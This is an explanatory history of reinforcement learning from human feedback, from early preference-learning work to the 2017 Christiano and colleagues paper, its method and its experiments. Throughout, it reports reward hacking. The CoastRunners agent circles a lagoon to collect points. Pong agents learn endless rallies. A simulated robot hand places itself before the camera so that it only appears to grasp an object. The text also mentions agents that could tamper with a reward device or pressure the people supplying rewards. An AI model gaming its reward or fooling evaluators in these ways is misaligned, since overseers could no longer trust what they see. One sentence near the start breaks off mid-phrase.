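# The origins of RLHF at DeepMind and OpenAI, and how OpenAI adopted it as an alignment method

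## Reward functions and earlier attempts to learn them from people

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. People compare samples of that behaviour and say which they prefer. A neural network, called the reward model, learns to predict those preferences, and the system then learns by trial and error to behave in ways that the reward model scores highly. The version now in use goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), a paper by Christiano, Leike and other researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI. DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory in London, and OpenAI is the San Francisco company that later released ChatGPT. OpenAI went on to apply the method to language models and made it part of its plans for alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what the people responsible for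 it intend.

Much of the method is older than that paper. Computer scientists had been trying since at least 2000 to build machines that could learn a goal from a person, and by 2012 several groups had published systems that learned from rankings of behaviour. They did this because of a weakness in how reinforcement learning defines a goal.

### The reward function as a statement of the goal

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by trial and error. At each step the system, which researchers call the agent, observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the policy, the part of the agent that chooses actions, to increase the total reward the agent collects, usually with later rewards counting for less than immediate ones. The rule that produces the reward is called the reward function. In the standard set-up, a programmer writes this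 rule, and it is the only statement of the goal that the training process uses.

The field's best-known example of a faulty reward function comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. In *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent that OpenAI had trained to play it. Most people take the object of the game to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal, and so had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets and turned in a large circle there, timing its movement to hit each target just as it reappeared. It scored on average 20 per cent more than human players, even though the boat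 repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track.

The learning algorithm had worked correctly. The agent had found a better way of collecting reward than its trainers knew of, but the reward was only a stand-in for what they wanted. DeepMind (2020) later explained the case as one of reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for steps towards a goal because it reaches the goal itself too rarely to learn from. Such rewards can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based", which roughly means that whatever the agent gains by entering a situation it loses again on leaving it, so going round in a loop earns nothing. The CoastRunners targets gave reward on every lap. In OpenAI's account, however, they were the game's own scoring and not a bonus someone had carelessly added, so anyone who treated the score as the goal would have had the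 same mismatch.

Could a more careful designer write a simplified reward that is always safe to maximise? A theoretical result from 2022 gives little hope of that. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a paper that opens with the same boat|

A pair of reward functions, one standing for the real goal and the other for its substitute, is unhackable if no change of policy can raise the substitute while lowering the real goal. Over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, two reward functions that rank policies differently can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, meaning that it scores every policy the same. This rules out a general guarantee, but useful unhackable pairs do exist for restricted sets of policies, so a substitute may still work in practice.

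### Why a slightly wrong reward worried safety researchers

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set out the general worry half a year before the CoastRunners post. The group came from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and included Paul Christiano and John Schulman, who both went on to work on RLHF at OpenAI. They wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. They left aside scenarios about superintelligent machines, arguing that these invite speculation and that the problem shows up in ordinary machine learning. Their running example was a robot that cleans an office.

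Suppose a cleaning robot earns reward for seeing no mess. It can get that reward by cleaning or by closing its eyes. If it instead earns reward for each mess it cleans up, it may make new ones. Amodei and colleagues called this reward hacking, where a solution satisfies the letter of the objective but defeats its purpose. They also gave a real example from outside RL, in which an evolutionary algorithm was supposed to design a circuit that kept time but instead produced a radio that picked up the regular emissions of a nearby computer.

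The paper attributed these failures to common causes, rather than to separate mistakes that each designer could fix by choosing a better objective. An agent sees the world only through sensors, so its designers often have to base the reward on what it perceives rather than on what is true. A more complicated agent has more strategies available, so it is more likely to find one that exploits a bug. A measure that tracks success under ordinary conditions may stop tracking it under strong optimisation, which economists know as Goodhart's law. For example, busy cleaners use more bleach, but a robot rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain. Finally, a physical device has to compute the reward, so an agent with enough influence over its surroundings could tamper with the device, or put pressure on the person if a person supplies the reward.

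"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" granted that in the simple systems of 2016 such faults might not occur, or that engineers could correct them without much harm. It predicted that the problem would get worse with more complex reward functions and with agents that act over longer periods, partly because an agent that has found an easy source of high reward has no reason to give it up. The evidence for this forecast was a set of scattered examples, which were persuasive because they came from fields as different as games, evolved hardware and online advertising.

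One cause on their list applies directly to RLHF. Many goals involve abstract concepts, and a reward function for them will probably need a learned component such as a neural network. A learned reward can be badly wrong in situations its training data didn't cover, and an agent that searches for high reward may find those situations. Learning the reward from people therefore removes the programmer's formula as a source of error but adds the learned model as a new one.

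The paper also discussed goals that are clear but take too long to check routinely. The ideal measure of the robot's work is how happy the user would be after spending a few hours examining the result. No user will do that for every training example, so training has to rely on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor. The paper called this problem scalable oversight and proposed studying it through semi-supervised RL, an idea from an informal essay by one of its authors. In this setup, the agent sees its true reward on only a small fraction of occasions, but its trainers still judge it on all of them. The agent could ignore the occasions when it doesn't see the reward, but it would then learn very slowly, so the challenge is to learn from those occasions too.

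The first approach they suggested was to train a model to predict the reward from what the agent observes, and to use its predictions when the agent can't see the actual reward. In their example, the robot learns that asking a person "is the room clean?" approximates a detailed inspection, and later that looking for dirt approximates asking the person. They thought this approach was very feasible. They proposed trying it first on a simple balancing task with the reward visible in a random 10 per cent of episodes, then on Atari video games, and then on tasks where a human supplies the reward directly.

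### Demonstrations

A person who cannot write down a goal may still be able to perform the task. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, a 2019 survey by Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, distinguishes two ways to learn from such a demonstration. In behavioural cloning, the system records what the person did in each situation and learns a policy that does the same. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell put into algorithmic form in 2000, the system first estimates the person's goal by looking for a reward function that would account for their behaviour, then trains on that reward by ordinary RL.

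*APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) describes how the inverse method works. The expert supplies a good run of the task, and the designer supplies a list of features that describe any situation, such as a vehicle's speed or whether it is hitting a pedestrian. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights. The program guesses the weights, computes the best policy for them, and then corrects them so that the expert's run scores higher than every policy produced so far. It repeats the last two steps until the policy's performance is close enough to the expert's.

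Demonstrations would probably have been enough for CoastRunners. OpenAI listed them as a remedy, since the vast majority of people try to finish the course and a system that imitated them would too. But people can't easily demonstrate how to move a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human one, and Zhang and colleagues point out that even skilled people perform some tasks poorly. Akrour and colleagues worked on swarms of robots, where the goal is a behaviour of the whole swarm, and an expert can neither show a single robot what to do nor say what its individual reward should be. Inverse reinforcement learning also needed informative features, which carry a lot of prior knowledge about the task, and it had to solve a complete RL problem in every round.

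The distinction between demonstrating a preference and stating one is blurry. In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) treated inverse reinforcement learning as the problem of finding out what an agent prefers by observing it. Their statistical method produces a probability distribution over the preferences that could explain the observed behaviour. Other researchers asked people for their preferences directly.

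### Ratings during the task

In 2008, Bradley Knox and Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin presented TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a system that a person trains by watching it act and expressing approval or disapproval. Judging a performance takes less skill than giving one, and Knox and Stone wanted anyone who understood a task to be able to train an agent to do it, even someone who could not program.

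The human trainer gives a stream of positive and negative signals. From these the system learns a model of the trainer's reward function, which predicts how the trainer would rate each possible action in a given situation. It then takes the action with the highest predicted rating. It does not add up future rewards as ordinary RL does, because an attentive trainer has already taken the consequences into account. A Tetris player, for example, disapproves of a badly placed piece immediately, long before it affects the score. The system therefore doesn't have to work out which of many earlier actions deserves credit for a later success.

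On Tetris, the agent with human trainers cleared more than 50 lines on average by its third game, learning an order of magnitude faster than the best agents that learned alone. This comparison covers only the speed of learning and doesn't show which kind of agent would eventually play better. The training sessions were also short. In the experiments reported in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), trainers without a computer science background were told to expect about ten minutes of practice and fifteen minutes of actual training.

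The meaning of a rating is less obvious. TAMER treats a rating as a judgement of the action itself, regardless of how good the agent has become. But people may stop praising a competent move once they expect it. A later system called COACH therefore treats a rating as a judgement of how much better or worse an action is than the agent's current behaviour. Another framework, Advise, treats it as a "right" or "wrong" label that is correct only with a certain probability. According to Zhang and colleagues, experiments with synthetic feedback showed that whether these algorithms converge depends critically on whether the feedback matches the interpretation built into them.

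The larger difficulty was how much of the trainer's time these systems needed. TAMER learned a reward model, so it could in principle keep predicting ratings after the trainer stopped giving them, but Knox and Stone used it on tasks that an agent can learn quickly. Some other systems that took live feedback learned only while a person was watching.

### Rankings and comparisons

Choosing the better of two behaviours requires less of a person than rating them. To give a rating, the person still has to produce a number, or at least a positive or negative sign, and do so consistently from one moment to the next.

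Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, argued for learning from preferences because numerical feedback is often unavailable in real domains, or designers make it up because the algorithm requires it. For example, anyone who uses RL to plan medical treatment has to assign a number to a patient's death, although it is easy to say that survival is better. Their approach learns to rank actions. In an early version, the program takes a situation, tries each available action in simulation, follows its current policy to the end, and orders the actions by their outcomes. A ranking learned from these orderings then becomes the new policy. This made RL compatible with qualitative judgements, but no expert took part yet. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, noted that the early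 version involved no explicit exchange between the agent and a human, and that it relied on a known reward function to order the actions.

In 2011, Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag, at a laboratory near Paris, introduced a method in which an expert gives feedback while a robot learns. The robot demonstrates a policy, and the expert says whether the demonstration is better or worse than the best one so far. The robot then updates its model of the expert's preferences, looks for a policy that should do better, and demonstrates that one. This reverses the roles in inverse RL, where the machine learns from a human's demonstrations.

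The program models the expert's preferences with a utility function, which scores a whole run. It groups the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters and describes each run by the fraction of time the robot spent in each cluster. The utility is a weighted sum of these fractions. After each ranking, the program finds the weights that put the better run of every pair ahead of the worse one by a clear margin, with a penalty for any pair it cannot fit. The 2017 paper describes the features in this line of work as hand-coded. In *APRIL*, by Akrour and colleagues, at least, the clustering produced them automatically, without knowledge of the domain, although the utility was still only a linear function of them.

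APRIL improved how the program chose which policy to demonstrate. Many different sets of weights are usually consistent with the rankings so far. For each candidate policy, they fall into two groups: those under which it would beat the current best run and those under which it would lose. The program estimates how useful the better of the two runs would be, averaged over both groups, and demonstrates the policy with the highest estimate. Because an exact calculation is impractical, APRIL uses a single set of weights to represent each group and a rough estimate of the group's probability.

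They tested the system on two small problems. In the mountain car problem, an underpowered vehicle has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. In a simulated cancer treatment, the policy sets a monthly drug dose for a year and has to balance tumour size against the drug's toxicity. APRIL matched inverse RL on both after about 15 rankings. Inverse RL needed only two rounds on the cancer problem and an average of seven on the mountain car, but it started with an expert's demonstration, whereas APRIL received one bit of information per round. The researchers concluded that a couple of dozen such bits could be enough for a competent policy. To keep the experiments reproducible, they used a fixed rule instead of a human to rank the runs. It preferred the run with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity, or the car that reached the top sooner. In work up to 2014, the same group also studied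 experts who make mistakes.

Akrour and colleagues also noted that an expert may like or dislike a run because of a fragment of it. In a system also from 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli at Oregon State University had the expert judge fragments directly. The expert saw two short runs that began from the same state and picked the one that looked more like the wanted behaviour. These clips lasted 10 or 20 steps in three of the four test problems, and 300 steps, or a few seconds of riding, in the fourth, which was balancing a bicycle. Wilson and colleagues thought short clips were easier to judge than complete solutions, and they pointed out that the expert needs no common language with the agent.

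What their system learned was a policy. It assumed that the expert had some target policy in mind and preferred whichever clip stayed closer to what that policy would have done. Each answer changed the probabilities of the possible target policies. The model allowed the expert to err, and to err more often when the clips were hard to tell apart. As in APRIL, the choice of question made a large difference on some tasks: on the mountain car, more than 500 randomly chosen questions were needed

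 to match what 50 well-chosen ones achieved. On the acrobot, a two-jointed robot that has to swing itself up into a handstand, 25 random questions sufficed and there was little left to improve.

These results also came from an automated expert, which judged each clip by comparing it with a good policy, as the learning model assumed. This favoured the system, since a real person might judge by something other than distance from an ideal run. The system also needed a simulator that could start from any chosen state, and its policies were simple functions of features the researchers had selected, with at most 100 adjustable parameters.

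### What the method took from economics and psychology

Every system that learns a score from choices relies on the assumption that such a score exists. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) trace that assumption from the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which contains the advice to weigh a good or an evil together with its probability, through Jeremy Bentham's calculus of pleasures to twentieth-century decision theory. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern justified the assumption mathematically by showing that a person whose preferences between gambles meet certain consistency conditions behaves as if maximising the expected value of some numerical utility. The word "reward" comes separately from psychology, where Edward Thorndike and B. F. Skinner studied how animals learn from the consequences of their actions.

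Economists have long inferred what people value from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. RLHF makes the same inference from choices between clips or texts. Lambert and colleagues cite Amartya Sen's 1973 objection that choosing something is different from judging it better. A worker who picks one of two clips under written instructions may be reporting a value, following the instructions, or reacting to how the options appear on the screen.

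Statistical models made it possible to place options on a scale using people's scattered choices between them. Louis Thurstone proposed in the 1920s that each option has an underlying value and that people do not always choose the more valuable one because of chance disturbances. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) shows how the assumed distribution of these disturbances determines the model. A bell curve gives the model that Wilson and colleagues used for their fallible expert. A slightly different curve gives the model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, in which the difference between two options' scores determines the probability that a person prefers one to the other. The 2017 paper adopted the Bradley-Terry model, and most later reward models descend from it.

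RL assumes that the same action in the same situation always earns the same reward, but people disagree with one another and change their minds, sometimes within a single labelling session. The 2012 experiments could not reveal this problem because their simulated experts had fixed criteria and did not get tired.

### The shortage of human time

By the mid-2010s, deep RL, which uses a neural network as the policy, could learn Atari games from the images on the screen, without a list of features from a designer. But it needed a great deal of practice. Zhang and colleagues cite millions of training samples for one video game, and Christiano and colleagues cite hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

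Rating a thousand hours of an agent's experience live, at a speed people can follow, would take one person 25 working weeks of 40 hours. That would cover one training run of one agent, and researchers usually need many runs. Earlier systems had needed only a few dozen judgements because their problems were small and their scoring rules simple, so their methods could not be applied directly. A neural network that judges play from screen images has much more to learn than a weighted sum over a short list of features, and nobody had yet shown how many human judgements it would need. Christiano and colleagues estimated that the amount of feedback had to fall by several orders of magnitude before deep RL with human feedback would be practical.

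## The 2017 method and its experiments

Christiano and colleagues reduced the need for human feedback by having the reward model supply the reward at every step, while a person only occasionally compared two short clips. They wanted a method for tasks where people can recognise good performance but cannot necessarily demonstrate it. It had to work with teachers who knew nothing about machine learning, on problems as large as those deep RL was already solving, and without taking much of the teachers' time.

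### Three processes at once

The method trains two neural networks side by side, a policy and a reward model. The reward model takes the agent's observation and action at one step and outputs a single number. For Atari games, its input was only the last four frames of the screen.

Three processes connect the policy and the reward model. In the first, the policy plays the game or moves the simulated robot, and a standard RL algorithm adjusts it to collect more of the reward that the model predicts. The policy never receives the game's own score. Meanwhile, the second process shows a person pairs of clips of this behaviour, each one to two seconds long. The person presses a key to choose the left or right clip, call a tie, or answer "can't tell". The third process adjusts the reward model to fit the answers collected so far and passes the new version back to the first process.

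These processes run at the same time, so the agent keeps practising while the person thinks. The reward for a given action can therefore change during training, as the model that computes it is updated. Because of this, Christiano and colleagues used policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly towards higher reward and which other researchers had already used with changing rewards. They used an algorithm called A2C for the Atari games and one called TRPO for the robots. They kept the settings that worked for ordinary RL, changing only a bonus in TRPO that encourages the agent to vary its actions. An agent that settles too early on one way of earning reward may not explore enough when the reward changes.

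The person answered most often at the start. On the robotics tasks, a quarter of all comparisons showed an untrained policy moving at random, and each Atari run began with 500 such comparisons. The questions then became less frequent, and on Atari they fell to half the initial rate after five million steps and a quarter after fifteen million. The early answers gave the policy a sensible goal, and the later ones covered situations that only a more skilled agent reached. On Atari, the program trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 answers so that old clips did not outweigh new ones.

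### From answers to a reward

A person's answer concerns a whole clip, but the agent needs a reward at every step. The reward model therefore scores each step separately, and the program adds up the scores. If R₁ is the total for the first clip and R₂ the total for the second, the Bradley-Terry model gives the predicted probability P that the person prefers the first:

$$P = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

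P is 50 per cent when the two totals are equal, and it rises towards 100 per cent as R₁ increasingly exceeds the other total. Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

Suppose each clip lasts 25 steps, as on Atari, and the model gives every step of the first clip 0.08 and every step of the second 0.04. The totals are then 2 and 1, and P is about 73 per cent. A loss function measures how far this prediction is from the person's actual answer:

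$$\text{loss} = -\mu_1 \ln P - \mu_2 \ln (1 - P)$$

Here μ₁ and μ₂ record the person's answer. They are 1 and 0 if the person chose the first clip, 0 and 1 if the second, and one half each for a tie. The program discards pairs that the person could not compare. Training adjusts the network to minimize the total loss over the stored comparisons.

As it stands, the formula treats a mistake as almost impossible when one clip is much better than the other. Real people make slips at a fairly constant rate, however easy the question. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that the person answers at random 10 per cent of the time. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, wrote the corrected prediction as 0.9P + 0.05. In the example this lowers the 73 per cent to 71 per cent, and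 the losses come out as follows:

| The person's answer | Loss, plain formula | Loss with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|
| First clip | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Second clip | 1.31 | 1.23 |
| Tie | 0.81 | 0.79 |

If the person chooses the first clip, training moves the two totals only a little further apart, because the model already predicted that choice. If the person chooses the second, training pushes the totals closer together, and under the plain formula this push is 2.7 times as strong. A tie also brings the totals closer together.

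The correction matters most for pairs whose totals are far apart. When the totals differ by 10 and the person picks the clip with the lower total, the plain formula gives a loss of 10 and the corrected one a loss of about 3, so a single mistake distorts the model much less. Half of all random answers are right by luck, so the assumed rate of random answers amounts to about 5 per cent wrong answers in clear cases. This was realistic, as Ibarz and colleagues later found that their human annotators were wrong 5 to 10 per cent of the time.

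People choose between clips without marking which moment decided their answer. Training can recover this only because similar moments appear in many clips. If people usually prefer clips in which an enemy ship explodes, a high score for the explosion fits their answers well. The answers also don't determine the zero point of the reward scale, because adding the same amount to every step raises both clips' totals equally and leaves P unchanged. The researchers therefore shifted and rescaled the rewards to an average of zero and a fixed spread before passing them to the agent.

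### Choosing which clips to show

A large network can fit a few thousand answers too closely and then score new clips badly. To reduce this risk, Christiano and colleagues usually trained three reward models, called an ensemble, and averaged their outputs. They trained each model on its own random resample of the answers, in which some answers appeared several times and others not at all. They also held back about 37 per cent of the data from each model, tested the model on it, and raised or lowered a penalty on large network weights according to the result.

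The ensemble also helped choose which pairs of clips to show the person. The program drew ten times as many pairs as it needed, had each of the three models predict the person's answer, and showed the person the pairs on which the predictions differed most. If two models predict different winners, the person's answer can be used to correct at least one of them, whereas an answer that all three predict with high confidence will probably add little.

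Choosing questions carefully had made a large difference in some of the 2012 experiments, but it did not help reliably in 2017. Some tasks went better when the researchers picked pairs of clips at random than when they picked pairs on which the reward models disagreed. They called their rule a crude approximation, since the ideal question is the one whose answer would help the learner most, and disagreement between models is only a rough guide to that. Ibarz and colleagues also found the rule no better than random choice, and dropped it along with the ensemble of models. Matthew Rahtz's *learning from human preferences*, an independent reimplementation, used random pairs and a single reward model because his early trials suggested that this was more likely to work. Rahtz wondered whether the rule picks too many strange clips and too few of the situations the agent usually faces.

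### Comparisons instead of scores

Christiano and colleagues used comparisons mainly because they found that people could compare clips consistently much more easily than they could score them consistently, especially on the robotics tasks and on behaviours for which no reward function existed. They gave no figures for this, but they did test whether a learner does better with error-free scores than with comparisons. In this test, they gave the reward model the true total reward of each clip and trained it to predict that number.

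On the robotics tasks, predicting comparisons still worked much better than predicting exact totals. The researchers thought this was probably because rewards in these tasks vary widely in size, which makes totals hard to predict, whereas a comparison requires only the right order. On Atari, they had limited all rewards to between −1 and 1, so the model in effect had to predict only whether a reward was positive or negative. The two approaches gave quite different results on individual Atari games, but neither was better overall.

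A comparison records which clip is better, but not by how much. Ibarz and colleagues point out that a clip with a reward of 10 gets the same label whether it loses to a clip with a reward of 11 or one with a reward of 100. The model can learn that the gaps differ only if it also sees pairs that include a reward in between.

The length of the clips was also a compromise. A longer clip gives the model more information per answer but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was happening, so shortening the clips further saved almost no time. Beyond a certain length, the time people needed grew in proportion to the clip's length. Christiano and colleagues aimed for the shortest clip in this proportional range. When they tried single frames on the robotics tasks, performance changed a great deal, and they estimated that they would have needed significantly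 more comparisons to get the same results.

### How the experiments measured success

Most of the experiments used tasks that already had a reward function. For each task, the researchers trained one agent on this true reward for comparison. They hid the reward from the other agents and used it to grade their results. Some of these agents learned from people's answers, and others from synthetic answers, which came from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. The synthetic answers let the researchers test the learning method without human error and repeat runs without collecting more answers from people.

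The environments could have revealed the goal in other ways, so the researchers removed these clues. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen, and also the speedometer in Enduro, a car-racing game. In the usual robotics tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls over, which is a clue that falling matters. The researchers removed such endings and, in the robotics tasks, replaced them with a penalty that the agent had to learn about like any other part of the reward.

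Most of the human answers came from contractors who did not know how the algorithm worked. They had to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and judge only what they could see in it, ignoring, for instance, whether the agent in one clip had more lives left. Before judging an Atari game, they played it for five minutes. They took three to five seconds on average to answer, and an experiment took between half an hour and five hours of human time.

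The contractors also received a short description of good behaviour for each task. For Cheetah, a running robot, good behaviour meant moving to the right as fast as possible. In these tests, people were conveying a goal that the researchers had already written down. The results show how well a few hundred or a few thousand comparisons can convey a stated goal, which is a narrower question than whether the method can find out what people want when nobody has stated it.

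### Simulated robots

The eight robotics tasks ran in the MuJoCo physics simulator and ranged from balancing a pole to making a four-legged body walk. Agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched those trained by RL on the true reward in all eight tasks, although their training was less stable. Human comparisons were usually only slightly less useful than synthetic ones, ranging from half as useful to equally useful depending on the task.

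The exception was Ant, the four-legged robot, where agents trained on people's answers did significantly better than those trained on synthetic answers. The researchers had told the contractors to judge the robot first on whether it was standing upright. The true reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but this hand-written bonus worked less well.

These comparisons between human and synthetic feedback need caution. Each result with human feedback came from a single run, whereas the other results were averages of five. For two of the tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, one of the researchers gave the feedback because time was short. Deep RL results can also vary widely when only the starting random numbers change, so a modest gap between one human run and five synthetic ones could easily be luck. Rahtz once re-ran a simple task three times with settings that had previously worked, and only one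 run succeeded.

With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, the agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward itself, even though the comparisons contained no information beyond that reward. The researchers suggested that the learned reward may be better shaped. A model trained only on comparisons of whole clips tends to give some reward to whatever usually comes just before success, which makes success easier to find. In the reviews published by NIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper in 2017, one reviewer found the result highly unexpected and the explanation unsatisfying. The conference version also mentions other possible causes, such as small changes in the relative scale of rewards.

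Rahtz trained an agent on the game Pong with synthetic answers based only on points won and lost. His reward model seemed to add a small reward each time the agent hit the ball, which fits the shaping explanation. He reported this as an impression from watching the graphs and did not test it.

### Atari games

The seven Atari games were harder. Ibarz and colleagues later listed approximate scores that the 2017 system reached on six of them using synthetic comparisons. The last column gives Christiano and colleagues' own assessment.

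| Game | Score with 3,300 comparisons | Score with 5,500 comparisons | Compared with RL on the true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 10,000 | Equal or close |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | Equal or close |
| Qbert | 5,000 | 13,000 | Near in the end, but slower |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 | Near in the end, but slower |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 | Never equal |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | Difficult for both |

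On the seventh game, Space Invaders, the agent never matched ordinary RL but often passed the first level.

With 5,500 human comparisons, the agent did about as well in most games as it did with the same number of synthetic ones, or slightly worse. Often it did about as well as it did with 40 per cent fewer synthetic comparisons. The researchers suggested that people had made errors and that different contractors on the same run had judged differently. Contractors also worked at uneven hours, so many answers could fall in one short stretch of the agent's development and few in another. As with the robots, each human result came from a single run.

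Qbert was the clearest failure. The player hops around a pyramid of blocks to change their colour. With human feedback, the agent never learned to beat the first level. The same system reached 13,000 points with synthetic answers, so the problem was probably the human judgements. Christiano and colleagues thought that short clips of the game might be confusing and hard to evaluate. Ibarz and colleagues later found that human answers missed fine distinctions, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two.

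On Enduro, human feedback worked better than the program's synthetic feedback. The player scores by overtaking other cars, which an agent acting at random hardly ever does. The synthetic answers were little help because few clips contained any overtaking to prefer. The human contractors tended to favour any progress towards passing a car, so the agent could learn from partial progress, and it ended up ahead of an agent trained by the same RL algorithm on the true score. DeepMind's announcement of the work, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), called the result superhuman. However, DQN, an older method that learns how valuable each action is, reached comparable scores from the ordinary game reward.

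The published accounts disagree about Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. In the DeepMind post, Leike and colleagues named it with Qbert as a game on which the system "failed to work at all". Christiano and colleagues wrote that the agent improved substantially and reached a score of 20, or 50 with enough comparisons. Their figures come from synthetic answers, while the post was mainly about human feedback, so the two accounts may refer to different runs. The two groups may also have judged the results by different standards. A score of 20 to 50 is respectable for a person, since an expert game tester who recorded demonstrations for Ibarz and colleagues averaged 38 points, but it is far below what RL can reach with the true score.

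The follow-up experiments suggest one way human feedback could go wrong on Breakout. Ibarz and colleagues gave annotators the same general instruction to judge only what happened in the clip, and found that on Breakout and Pong the annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The resulting reward sometimes made dropping the ball worthwhile for the agent, because the restart gave it an easy hit.

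### The backflip and other new behaviours

The method was meant to teach behaviour for which no reward function exists. To test this, Christiano and colleagues taught Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do backflips by giving the feedback themselves. The robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat the movement from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of one person's time. In the same period, the policy gathered about 70 hours of experience in a simulator that ran much faster than real time, according to OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017).

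OpenAI also tried the usual approach to the backflip, spending two hours writing a reward function by hand. The function multiplied the robot's backward rotation by a factor that grew with its height and depended slightly on other aspects of its motion. It produced a backflip, but OpenAI judged the result much less elegant than the one from human feedback. This was an informal comparison of a single behaviour, and the judges had helped develop the human-feedback method. The example still illustrates why the researchers cared about tasks like this, because a backflip is easier to recognise than to define in a formula.

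With 800 comparisons, again in under an hour, the researchers taught Half-Cheetah, a two-legged running robot, to move forward on one leg. With about 1,300, they taught an agent playing Enduro to drive level with other cars, although the game rewards overtaking them. The agent stayed almost exactly level for much of the time but had trouble when the background changed, such as when the weather changed in the game.

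Rahtz reproduced the Enduro behaviour with his own human feedback, in a version of the game without changing weather. He collected the comparisons and trained the agent in about two and a half hours. He noticed that his comparisons had covered nearly every position a car could take on the track, so it was unclear whether the reward model had learned a general rule about keeping level with other cars or had memorised which positions he preferred. The same doubt applies to any test in which the clips can cover most of the situations the agent will encounter.

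### How much human time the method saved

An Atari run lasted 50 million steps, or about 926 hours at normal playing speed. The contractors spent about five hours making 5,500 comparisons, in which they saw at most 275,000 steps. That is just over half a per cent of the agent's experience, consistent with the paper's claim of less than 1 per cent. The paper's abstract on the conference website and the DeepMind post both give a figure of about 0.1 per cent, which is too low for these Atari runs.

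The preprint includes a cost estimate that the conference version leaves out. Training an Atari agent took about a day on a rented machine and cost around $25. Five thousand comparisons took roughly five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage. Christiano and colleagues concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further would gain little, because computing already cost nearly as much as the labour. Leike and colleagues, however, wrote that several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips was still too many for real-world problems.

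The estimate covers one successful run, and getting there can take far more time and money. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, Rahtz (2018) says he expected the project to take three months of his spare time, but it took eight. He spent about $850 on computing, partly because he had to repeat each run with different random seeds to trust a result. For a couple of months, his training runs failed because he had scaled the rewards and pixel data incorrectly, even though the reward model was predicting preferences well.

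### Endless rallies and a false grasp

The researchers published two cases in which the agent learned behavior they did not want. In one, they collected all the comparisons at the start and then trained the agent on a reward model that no longer changed. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to win them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

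Christiano and colleagues attributed this to the agent encountering different situations as it learns, so that a reward model fitted to early play captures only part of the true reward. Leike and colleagues added that the agent keeps exploring after the feedback stops, so the model has to estimate rewards for situations on which no one has given feedback. If an estimate is too high, the agent learns to seek out that situation. In Pong, an untrained player misses most balls and rarely wins a point, so the model probably learned a lot about losing from the early clips but very little about winning.

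The rallies resulted from the timing of the questions, not from human error, since the experiment used synthetic answers that were all correct. If the questions continue during training, some of the new clips will show long rallies, and a person who compares one with a winning shot can correct the reward. Christiano and colleagues concluded that feedback has to continue alongside RL.

Continuing feedback can hide weaknesses in the reward model, though, because the policy and the model develop together and the experiments graded only the policy. One of the conference's reviewers had asked how closely the learned reward matched the true one. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tested this by freezing a finished reward model and training a new agent on it from scratch, using the Half-Cheetah robot and synthetic comparisons. The longer the original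 agent had practised between rounds of comparisons, the better it performed, but the worse the new agent did. The researchers suspected that, because most of the clips after long practice showed skilled running, the model had learned too little about the clumsy movements a new agent begins with.

McKinney and colleagues also found a benefit of the ensemble that the 2017 experiments had not shown. In a small test world with two rooms, a single reward model sometimes gave mistakenly high scores to places the original agent had rarely visited, and new agents were drawn to them. Averaging five models lowered these scores, and every new agent then did at least as well as the original. They cautioned that averaging might not work as well on larger problems.

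The other published failure appears in OpenAI's announcement but not in the paper. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The people watching the clips approved of this behavior because they could not judge depth from a flat picture.

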